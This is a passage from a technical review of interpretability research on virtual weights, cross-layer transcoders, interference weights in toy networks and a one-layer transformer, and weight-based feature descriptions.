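| N | −3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

P has by far the largest positive virtual weight, but it is never active on the same token as t, so its ERA and TWERA are both zero. Q's virtual weight is 0.2, a tenth of P's. The product of Q's and t's activations is 20 on each of the first two tokens, which averages to 4 over all ten. The average activation of t is 1, so Q's TWERA is 0.2 × 4 / 1 = 0.8, the largest in the table. R coactivates with t as often as Q does and has a higher ERA than Q, but its TWERA is lower because t is only weakly active when R is.

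When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the game feature by TWERA, many more of them made sense. The other game-naming feature and the ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top, and many unrelated features dropped out.

They also point out that TWERA does more than remove interference. Many connections with extremely small virtual weights had a large TWERA, so coactivation determined which connections looked important. *Circuit Insights* also objects that TWERA depends on the text used to measure coactivation, which limits its reliability as a weight-based method. For example, the same network could have different global weights if coactivation were measured on legal documents rather than computer code.

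The other problem is inhibition, which feature N in the table illustrates. Suppose that t would be active on tokens 7 and 8 if N did not suppress it. N then determines whether t is active on those tokens, but the two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar people and topics suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we have to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive. A filter based on coactivation tends to discard these inhibitory connections.

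TWERA is therefore best understood as a summary of how a network uses its connections on a particular body of text. This is useful, but it lacks much of the original appeal of virtual weights, which was that they also hold for untested inputs.

### The addition circuit

The other remedy is to restrict the features to a narrow domain, which leaves the virtual weights unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on addition, with prompts such as "calc: 36+59=". If both numbers run from 0 to 99, there are only 10,000 prompts, so one can run them all and plot a feature's activation on a 100-by-100 grid. The grid completely describes when the feature is active within this domain. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular lattice of points means it responds to particular final digits.

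The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows several calculations running in parallel. One computes the final digit, which is 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Others estimate the sum with different degrees of precision. The last layers combine these results, so a sum of about 92 that ends in 5 becomes 95.

The features involved fall into three main groups. *Operand features* respond to the exact or approximate value of one of the two numbers. *Lookup-table features* respond to a combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. *Sum features* respond to a property of the result, such as a final digit of 5.

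The lookup-table features are necessary because of how features add up their inputs. Suppose that a feature receives information directly from the two operands x and y. Its score is then one number that depends on x, plus one that depends on y, plus a constant. It follows that

score(1, 4) + score(2, 3) = score(1, 3) + score(2, 4)

since both sides contain the same terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, so both scores on the left must be above its threshold. At least one score on the right must then be above the threshold as well, and the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, where the sum is not 5. No feature can therefore respond to a general sum in a single step. There has to be an intermediate layer of features for particular combinations, whose activations a sum feature can then add up.

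To extend the analysis from one prompt to all sums, the researchers kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. For 18L they published a map of 2,931 such features. These form about 4 million pairs, compared with some 50 trillion for a dictionary of 10 million features. The researchers judged that most of the remaining connections made sense. Operand features connect to lookup-table features, which connect to sum features, and all three also affect the output directly. For example, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both have positive weights to features for saying a number that ends in 5.

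Unlike TWERA, this filter can keep an inhibitory connection between two features that are never active on the same sum, because it selects features one at a time. It still needs data to select the features, and the map still leaves out attention, which has to bring information about both numbers to the "=" token before the features there can combine it.

Addition is also an unusually favourable case, because the grids show exactly what each feature does. When the researchers labelled the same features from ordinary text examples, they made many mistakes. For example, they mistook a feature for "6 + 9" for a general feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. Most of what a language model does has no such grid to check labels against. The researchers had some success with refusals, where features for harmful requests had inputs from features for specific kinds of harm, but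 they found most global connections difficult to understand.

Researchers tested the graph for 36 + 59 by reversing the activations of groups of features in Haiku. When they reversed the group for the final digit of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, reversing the group for the final digit of 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These experiments support the idea that the model handles the final digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. However, they tested the attribution graph for one prompt, not the map of virtual weights.

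### The replacement and the original

These weights describe the original model only if the CLT uses the same steps as that model to compute its outputs, a property that Ameisen and colleagues call *mechanistic faithfulness*. Showing that the outputs match isn't enough to establish this property. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways.

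Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features and checked whether the original model responded as the CLT predicted. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the attribution graph and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank all feature pairs in the same order. Part of this agreement comes from the design of the test. With attention patterns frozen, removing a feature's output almost has to affect the features that read it directly, so only the indirect effects are informative.

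A broader test compared the effects of the same change in the original model and in the version of the CLT built for a single prompt. That version adds back the CLT's errors as constants, so the two models agree exactly before any change. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between their responses was about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew with every layer after that. The size of the CLT version's response was less accurate than its direction, perhaps because that version also freezes normalization.

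These results give moderate support to connections across a layer or two, but CLT connections can be much longer. A virtual weight from layer 2 to layer 15 is a single step in the CLT, but it covers thirteen layers of the original model, each of which can change in response to the feature's output. The researchers reply that their experiments on particular circuits usually had the expected effects, but concede that this is a coarse check because they typically changed several features at once and used the layers where the effect was largest.

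### Skipped steps

A CLT can misrepresent a model's intermediate steps, as with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the correct answer is Denmark. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. These also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph reduces the Copenhagen path to features in layer 1 and doesn't show the interaction with Denmark features. Ameisen and colleagues say that if this interaction also occurs in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

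Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the training objective encourages such shortcuts. Besides accuracy, CLT training rewards sparsity through a penalty on each active feature:

penalty = λ × tanh(c × ‖D‖ × a)

Here a is the feature's activation, λ and c are constants, and ‖D‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder vectors. If an early feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer and then also writes one to a second layer, its ‖D‖ rises from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. If a separate feature in the later layer wrote the second vector instead, it would add its own penalty, with a ‖D‖ of 1. Writing to nine layers in this way would take either one feature with a ‖D‖ of 3 or nine features with a ‖D‖ of 1 each. The tanh function levels off for large values, so extra decoder vectors add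 almost nothing to the penalty for a strongly active feature. Training therefore favours early features that write the results of later computations directly.

Lange and colleagues demonstrated this on a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and answers "yes" only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. The researchers trained a CLT that reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that give the answer "yes". The CLT's weights thus connect the inputs directly to the answer, whereas the real network computes the answer from the comparisons and can't do so if the second-layer neuron is removed.

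The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model computes intermediate results, or what will happen if they edit a middle layer. It doesn't affect output predictions, because the network has only 16 possible inputs and the CLT is right on all of them.

It is harder to establish whether the same thing happens in language models. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. This fits their argument, but nobody knows the true circuits of these models, and the per-layer transcoders could instead be adding intermediate steps that the models don't use.

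The greater-than task offers a partial check, because Hanna and colleagues had already identified the neurons that GPT-2 small uses for it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT with 589,824 features, applied to the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The CLT had interpretable features that favour later years, but they differed from the neurons. Some of the most influential features favoured much the same end years regardless of the start year. Others had an effect only for a narrow range of start years, such as one that worked only for 06 to 14 and another that worked only for 11. These narrow features look like entries in a lookup table. However, Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt with the start year 11, which would favour features specific to that year.

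### Comparing Jacobians

A transcoder that skips no layers can also produce the right output through a mechanism the original layer doesn't use. Olah showed this with a layer that replaces each input by its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per input can do this exactly, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learns that solution. Olah then repeatedly added one input p, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, to the training data. The transcoder then learned an extra feature, absent from the original layer, that recognizes p and outputs p.

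The transcoder's derivatives at p differ from the original layer's. Suppose that the extra feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), that it writes this number to each of the first three outputs, and that no other feature is active on p. At p, the activation is 1 and the output is correct. If we lower x₁ to 0.9, the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). In the transcoder, each of these outputs depends on all three inputs, although it should depend on only one.

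This suggests comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP layer it replaces. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did so on 18L by treating each Jacobian as one long vector and calculating the cosine similarity between the two. Larger transcoders tended to match the MLP's Jacobian less well, so adding more features may not solve the problem.

Some mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's is unavoidable, because each active feature adds only one rank-1 matrix to the transcoder's. With 50 active features, its rank is at most 50, while the MLP's can be far higher. Lindsey and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the CLT paper, propose a replacement layer whose units each multiply the residual stream by a whole matrix when they are active. Its Jacobian matched the MLP's substantially better at the same sparsity. They also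 criticize the lookup-table account of addition as accurate in a sense but inefficient, and think it misses the geometric structure in which models seem to represent numbers.

The new units give a better match but have no fixed decoder vector, so a connection between two features now depends on which units are active between them. One can still calculate from the weights what a given unit would carry from one feature to another. When the researchers ranked pairs of features this way, they found the results hard to interpret and again suspected interference.

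Olah proposes keeping transcoders and adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, which removed the memorized feature in the toy example. But Olah doesn't think a perfect match is desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the MLP's Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, and a good description should leave them out. So a low similarity score is not conclusive evidence that a transcoder is wrong.

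### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined where the agreement between the Jacobians comes from. In 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found many features that closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the neuron. In most of these transcoders, neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers.

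In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, and in most of the configurations they tried, most of the features that appeared both times were neuron features.

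Arithmetic also appears to depend heavily on neuron features. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing their contributions lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features write to the same part of the residual stream, but none had a strong effect.

How well a virtual weight reflects the model may therefore differ from one connection to another. The virtual weight between two neuron features roughly approximates a number that one could calculate from the model's own neurons. There is much less evidence that virtual weights between other features correspond to anything in the model. This problem may be worse in CLTs than in other transcoders. In two public CLTs, features that relied more on writing to later layers tended to resemble neurons less,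 with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this finding preliminary.

There are good reasons not to dismiss the other features. The score of 0.3 is weaker evidence against them than it appears, since a selection of the model's own most active neurons did only as well or somewhat better in late layers. The comparison also covers only very small changes to the input, and a feature could matter for larger ones. Transcoders also represent some things that single neurons don't. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. In 75.6% of cases, the text that activated the transcoder feature most strongly contained the phrase, compared with almost none for the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. Testing this would require changing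 the features and measuring the effect on the model.

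## Interference weights in a toy network and a one-layer transformer

Ameisen and colleagues blamed interference weights for the unrelated connections they found in 18L, but they had no direct evidence. A poor dictionary can also produce unrelated connections, since a feature that mixes two meanings also mixes their connections. Interference is harder to remove because it gives misleading weights even to correct features. Researchers at Anthropic have studied it in toy networks, where they knew the right connections in advance, and in a transformer small enough that they could measure how individual virtual weights affect its predictions.

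### Features that share dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream has to carry three features. Three unit vectors are farthest apart at 120°, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that the network only has to copy each feature, and reads it with the same vector that wrote it. The virtual weight from each feature to its own copy is then 1, and its weights to the other two copies are −0.5. These negative weights look like inhibition between the features, although the task doesn't connect them.

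A ReLU on the output often hides the problem. If only the first feature is active, with an activation of 1, the scores of the three copies are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so the output is exactly right. If the second feature is also active, at 0.5, the scores become 0.75, 0 and −0.75. The first copy is now too weak and the second has disappeared. Such errors are rare when features are rarely active together, so a network can do better overall by representing more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small trained networks and linked the arrangement of their features to regular geometric shapes.

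No arrangement avoids the unwanted dot products. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, where n is larger than m, the average squared dot product between two different vectors is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

With three vectors in two dimensions this is 0.25, the square of the −0.5 above. With 100 vectors in 20 dimensions it is about 0.04, so a typical dot product has magnitude about 0.2. More dimensions make the dot products smaller, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

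The same thing happens to connections between two different layers. Olah analysed this in a short piece on "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Imagine that there is an ideal weight from every feature i in one layer to every feature j in the next, and that the model has to add all of these up in one small matrix. If the u's are the directions of the earlier features and the v's those of the later ones, the weight that we then observe between features k and l is

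observed(k → l) = sum over all i and j of ideal(i → j) × (u_i · u_k) × (v_j · v_l)

For unit vectors, the term with i = k and j = l is the ideal weight, and the other terms are interference. For example, if two source features have a dot product of 0.3 and two target features have a dot product of 0.2, an ideal weight of 2 between one source and one target adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12 to the weight between the other source and the other target. Interference can be positive or negative, and Olah noted that some of it seems to be useful.

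Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, later questioned whether a model adds its ideal weights together. In their counterexample, a network must double each of two features but has only one dimension to store them in. The network gives them opposite directions, +1 and −1, and a single weight of 2 then doubles both. The formula above would give 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, twice the correct weight. This matters for recovering the ideal weights mathematically, because the standard techniques for recovering sparse information from a compressed version assume linear compression.

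### Early signs in a language model

Much of Anthropic's thinking about interference weights goes back to a study of a real but very small language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. For each feature, they calculated *logit weights*, which are virtual weights from the feature to the model's output. A *logit* is the score a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

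One feature was active on Arabic script. Most of its logit weights formed a large cluster around zero, and a much smaller cluster of high weights belonged to tokens for Arabic characters. The researchers also trained a second transformer, identical except for its random seed, and found a very similar Arabic feature in it. They plotted the two features' logit weights against each other. The Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, but the weights in the central cluster showed little relation between the models. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the model would ideally have set the weights in this cluster to zero, but could not because of superposition.

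The two clusters were clearly separate for Arabic, but they overlapped for a feature active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. This is partly because many base64 tokens also occur in other text. For example, the token "fr" can be part of a base64 string, but it is also an abbreviation for French, so a moderate weight to it might be sensible.

### A network that copies its input

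To study interference where the right answer is known, Olah and colleagues reused the standard network from *Toy Models of Superposition*:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x lists the activations of 100 features, each of which is active on 2% of inputs. The matrix W compresses them into 20 dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ expands them again. Training rewards the network for making x′ match x. The virtual weights between the input features and their copies are the entries of

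U = WᵀW

The original study treated this network as a way to store features, while Olah and colleagues treated it as a very simple circuit in which every feature should connect only to its own copy. Ideally, U would have ones on its diagonal and zeros in the other 9,900 places, but this is impossible because the network passes the features through only 20 dimensions.

They offer two definitions of interference. The *ideal-weight definition* compares each observed weight with the one the features would have if they didn't have to share dimensions, and counts the difference as interference. The *loss definition* considers the observed weights one at a time. It sets a single weight to zero and measures the effect on the loss:

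ΔL(U_ij) = loss without U_ij − loss of the full network

A weight is real if removing it makes the loss clearly worse, and interference if removing it makes no difference or improves the loss.

These definitions can disagree. If a connection should have a weight of 1 but the trained network has 0.7, the missing 0.3 is interference under the ideal-weight definition, while the whole weight is real under the loss definition. They can also disagree when the weight should be zero. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks that arrange correlated features so that interference strengthens the signal. If two features usually occur together, a small positive weight from one to the copy of the other may improve the output, although a perfect copying circuit has no such connection.

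One could look for the ideal weights by training all the entries of U directly, without the 20-dimensional bottleneck. Olah and colleagues point out that this training might add useful connections that the original network never represented, and that in a network with several matrices it might change the features themselves. They therefore use the loss definition for most of their analysis.

They trained a second copy of the toy network from a different random seed and compared the two sets of virtual weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. The Arabic feature had shown the same pattern, but this time the researchers knew that interference had caused it. They had stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from the language model. With longer training, the real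 weights agreed perfectly between the two networks. The interference weights became more structured but still did not agree.

Interference weights can also be large. In one fully trained version, the features formed pentagons, with angles of 72° and 144° between features. The dot product of two unit vectors at 144° is −0.81, not much smaller in magnitude than a real weight of 1. Another experiment used two groups of 100 features, and each input activated two features from the same group. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. The large negative weights likely arise because they do no harm. When a feature from one group is active, the outputs for the other group should all be zero, and the ReLU turns negative scores into zero.

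Whether researchers can ignore interference weights depends on what they want to know. These weights are part of the computation, and both *Toy Models of Superposition* and Olah and colleagues connect interference with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. With typical interference weights of 0.2, an attacker who activated ten features with positive weights to the same wrong output could raise its score by 2, more than a real weight of 1 contributes at the same activation. Olah and colleagues think that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, can probably focus on the real weights, though they are not fully convinced. They suggest that the prospect of a global analysis may depend on whether they are right.

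### When size does not separate the weights

In the copying network, one could find most of the real weights just by looking for the largest positive ones. Olah and colleagues wanted an example as difficult as the base64 feature, so they replaced the copying task with a random circuit:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

This circuit has 128 input features and 128 outputs. The matrix A divides the inputs and outputs into eight blocks of 16 and connects them only within blocks. About a tenth of the entries within blocks are random numbers between 0 and 1, and all other entries are zero, which leaves about 205 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones. The bias v is −0.1 everywhere, and each input feature is active 30% of the time. The network has to imitate the circuit through only 16 dimensions, using one matrix to compress the input and a separate one to expand it. The virtual weights are the product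 of these two matrices.

In the trained network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. This example took some effort to find. With other settings, two networks with different seeds often learned the same arrangement, or arrangements that made opposite choices about which weights to represent. The researchers also found no version that kept the desired behaviour when trained to convergence. The example shows that the overlap can happen, but not how common it is.

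They then tested four quick ways of finding the real weights, checking each against the loss definition, which counted a weight as real if its ΔL was above 0.0001. The first used the size of the weight. The second and third, ERA and TWERA, multiply the weight by coactivation statistics. The fourth used only how often the two features are active together.

The usual measures of such a method are *precision*, the share of selected weights that are real, and *recall*, the share of real weights that it selects. Recall counts every real weight equally, however important it is, so Olah and colleagues replaced it with the total ΔL of the selected weights and found the results much more promising. This total can still be misleading because it adds up effects measured one weight at a time. If two weights can substitute for each other, removing either one may not raise the loss, even though removing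 both raises it substantially.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, tested the methods in a way that allows for such interactions. They kept the k highest-ranked virtual weights, set all the others to zero at once, and measured the loss for different values of k. They also added methods that learn the ranking, including their own, which gives each weight a score. At every training step, it draws a new k at random, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring weights, weakens the others, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because k keeps changing, the method learns a single ranking that works for any number of weights.

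The learned rankings did far better than all four quick methods. The best one ordered the interference weights by how much harm they did, and leaving out the most harmful ones gave a lower loss than using the full network. Arora and colleagues could consistently reproduce the harder network's behaviour only when they froze the compressing matrix during training, another sign that the example depends on its exact settings.

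A network can't change its virtual weights one at a time, so training can't necessarily remove the harmful ones, even though the loss improves without them. In the example with three features, setting the −0.5s to zero leaves a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which needs three dimensions, so the two-dimensional network can't represent it.

### A transformer written out as virtual weights

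Nobody knows the ideal weights for a real language model, but researchers can still measure how a virtual weight affects the loss. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens on English text and computer code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. They left out normalization, so the virtual weights don't depend on a scale that changes from token to token.

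They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions in the text, features and logits. Each input is a combination of one of 4,096 tokens and one of 1,024 positions, which gives 5,120 possible sources. The weights fall into six families:

| Family | What the weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | Direct effect of a token or position on the next-token scores | 21 million |
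| Tokens → features | Direct effect of a token or position on a transcoder feature | 21 million |
| Features → logits | Effect of a feature on the next-token scores | 17 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | What a head carries from an attended token to the scores | 84 million |
| Tokens → OV → features | What a head carries from an attended token to a feature | 84 million |
| QK (query–key) | How strongly one token or position makes a head attend to another | 105 million |

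The weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded version gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The weights therefore describe the model accurately, and any that make no sense are not the result of a bad approximation. The families of weights that don't involve features don't depend on the transcoder.

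### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of a virtual weight. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. Its *helpfulness* is the average increase in the loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Helpfulness is the same as ΔL in the toy model.

Effectiveness is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, applied here to the output with and without the weight. If a lists what the weight adds to each logit on one token, and p is the model's probability for each possible next token, then

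effectiveness = ½ × E[Var_p(a)]

where E is the average over a text sample and Var_p is the variance of the additions, with each possible token counted according to its probability. The variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Statisticians know this kind of estimate as *Fisher information*. A weight w that affects a single logit has a simpler formula:

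effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p(1 − p)]

Here s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the target token.

A large weight can be ineffective. Suppose a source is active on one token in a thousand, with s = 1. A weight of 2 to a next token that has a probability of 0.5 when the source is active has an effectiveness of ½ × 4 × 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.0005. A weight of 4 to a next token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000000008. The second weight is twice as large but more than 60,000 times less effective. It changes the token's probability by a factor of about 55, but the probability is negligible both before and after the change.

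For weights to features, ERA and TWERA give no credit to a source that keeps its target inactive. Turner and colleagues instead recalculate the target's activation without the weight. If a feature's score is −1 and one source contributes −3, the score without that source would be 2. If 2 is above the feature's threshold, the feature would have been active, so their method credits the weight with keeping it inactive.

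There is also an exact formula for the helpfulness of a weight to a single logit. On one token, removing the weight changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if the target is the correct next token

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), if it is not

With s = 1, w = 2 and p = 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 when the target is correct and lowers it by 0.57 when it isn't. The weight is then helpful overall only if the target is correct more than 28% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and do harm on others, so it takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight helps on average. Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights from about 537 million tokens. For helpfulness, they mostly used samples of weights, with up to a billion tokens, because the calculation takes a lot of compute for weights that don't go directly to the logits.

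### Reading individual weights

One of the training texts contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals, and the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

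The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" is to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, this weight can only make the model's predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that the model gives it almost no probability. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other tokens near the top are also plausible continuations in capital letters.

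This is the best evidence so far that interference weights exist in a trained transformer. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly learned feature can't explain it. The training data also rule out that the connection is useful in some context the researchers overlooked.

The same example shows why size is a poor guide. The median weight from "IN" to the logits is about a third the size of the largest, so no small group of weights clearly stands out. Effectiveness varies by a factor of ten billion, and its median is 1/10,000 of its maximum. But the weights still don't divide neatly into effective and ineffective ones, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

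Large weights can be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are to the East Asian full stop and to byte tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. The strongest negative weights are to pieces of European-language text such as " fran", which also makes sense. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size changes the top of the list very little.

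Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness ranks them lower, but some of the feature's more effective weights are harmful too. Effectiveness is useful for finding weights that matter, and most of those are helpful, but it doesn't measure whether a weight helps or harms.

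The hardest example is a feature that is active on line breaks in blocks of consecutive, similar declarations in code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. The weight from the line-break token is positive but very small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. A reader might guess from these weights that the feature detects certain positions.

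Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and these two contributions almost exactly cancel. Together they supply at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The most effective weights are the negative ones from whitespace tokens, along with the one from the line break. Attention sends the feature a signal that the text is the right kind of code, about equally strong on line breaks and on other whitespace. The negative weights then cancel this signal everywhere except on line breaks. With made-up numbers, if attention contributes 5 and the threshold is 3, a whitespace weight of −4 keeps the feature inactive, while a line-break weight of 0.2 lets it become active.

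The strongest positive weights alone therefore don't show how the feature works. The weights did contain that information, but the researchers found it by measuring effectiveness on text and checking how the contributions from positions combined in 271 passages.

### How many weights can go

To see whether these examples are typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights with widely varying effectiveness. Ineffective weights had almost no effect on the loss, moderately effective weights were sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful, and the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense because training puts much more pressure on weights with a large effect on the output than on those with little.

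The researchers then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss is in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
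| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

The model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing all tokens with equal probability. Removing 70% of the weights therefore loses only about 0.2% of what the model learned. Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every level. But 15% of the weights is still 50 million, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Cutting the expanded model to 1% of its weights, roughly the original number of parameters, made its predictions much worse.

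A better filter might do more, since effectiveness can't separate moderately helpful weights from harmful ones. To see how much more, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 weights sampled at random from all six families. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average, and another 12.7% had no effect. Many of the positive averages could be due to chance, but the significantly helpful weights alone made up tens of percent of the sample. A filter that keeps every helpful weight would therefore leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

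Most of these weights help very little, so it may be reasonable to drop them. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, while keeping 99% would take 13.6%. The 2.43% figure is the most encouraging result in the study, but it is quite uncertain because it depends on fewer than 200 weights in the sample, and adding up individual effects doesn't show what would happen if all the other weights were removed at once. Nobody has tested a model pruned this way, because that would require knowing the helpfulness of all 331 million weights.

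### Looking for a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading circuits from a model's weights. They suspect that no other way of scoring the weights would do much better, because so many of the weights are at least slightly helpful. The success of learned rankings in the toy network is only weak evidence against this, because only about 1% of the possible connections in that network were real by design. A perfect filter could therefore leave a very sparse circuit in the toy network, but it might not in the transformer.

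Turner and colleagues think the main problem is the *basis*, the set of units between which they calculate the weights. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose any of 100 word endings makes any of 100 word beginnings from the same language more likely. Connecting each ending to each beginning takes 10,000 weights, all helpful. With an extra unit for the language, 200 weights are enough. They suggest that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might simplify the model in this way. They also note that some of their transcoder features still respond to several unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably mix several functions too.

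They haven't found such a basis, but their measurements could help researchers recognize one, since a good basis should let them discard the vast majority of weights without much loss. Sparsity alone would not be enough, because researchers who train models to have few connections have found that small, interpretable circuits can still misrepresent how a model works.

Effectiveness and helpfulness are difficult to apply to larger models. Effectiveness is hard to calculate when a weight acts through many later layers, and measuring helpfulness for every weight takes a lot of compute even in this tiny transformer. Turner and colleagues therefore still see a use for measures that need little compute, such as ERA and TWERA. They also found that effectiveness gives results similar to those of a modified form of expected attribution.

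Researchers have to run the model to measure effectiveness and helpfulness, as they do for TWERA, so the results depend on the text they use. Turner and colleagues used English and code, and some of the weights they discarded might matter for a very different kind of text.

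## Describing features from their weights

In their blind studies, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out by hand what nine features respond to. The transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, have more than 400,000 features in total, so describing them all requires an automatic method. The usual method is to collect passages that activate a feature and have a large language model, the *explainer*, summarize what they have in common. The result depends on the choice of passages and on the explainer, which is itself a black box. *Circuit Insights* presents an alternative called WeightLens, which describes a transcoder feature with a list of tokens and needs neither a collection of text nor an explainer.

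### Candidates from the weights, checks from the model

WeightLens relies on two assumptions. The first is that a virtual weight means something only if it is far larger than the others, since the rest could be interference. The second is that a token which really characterizes a feature will activate it in any context, or with no context at all. For each feature, the method has three steps:

1. Compare the feature's vectors with the vocabulary. The feature's de-embedding gives candidate *input tokens*. The dot products of its decoder vector with the model's output vectors give *output tokens*, which the feature makes more likely. Only outliers count, with a cut-off of 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 small and 4.5 for the other models.
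2. Calculate the virtual weights from the features in every earlier layer. Keep the sources that stand out by at least 3 standard deviations, and add their input tokens to the candidates.
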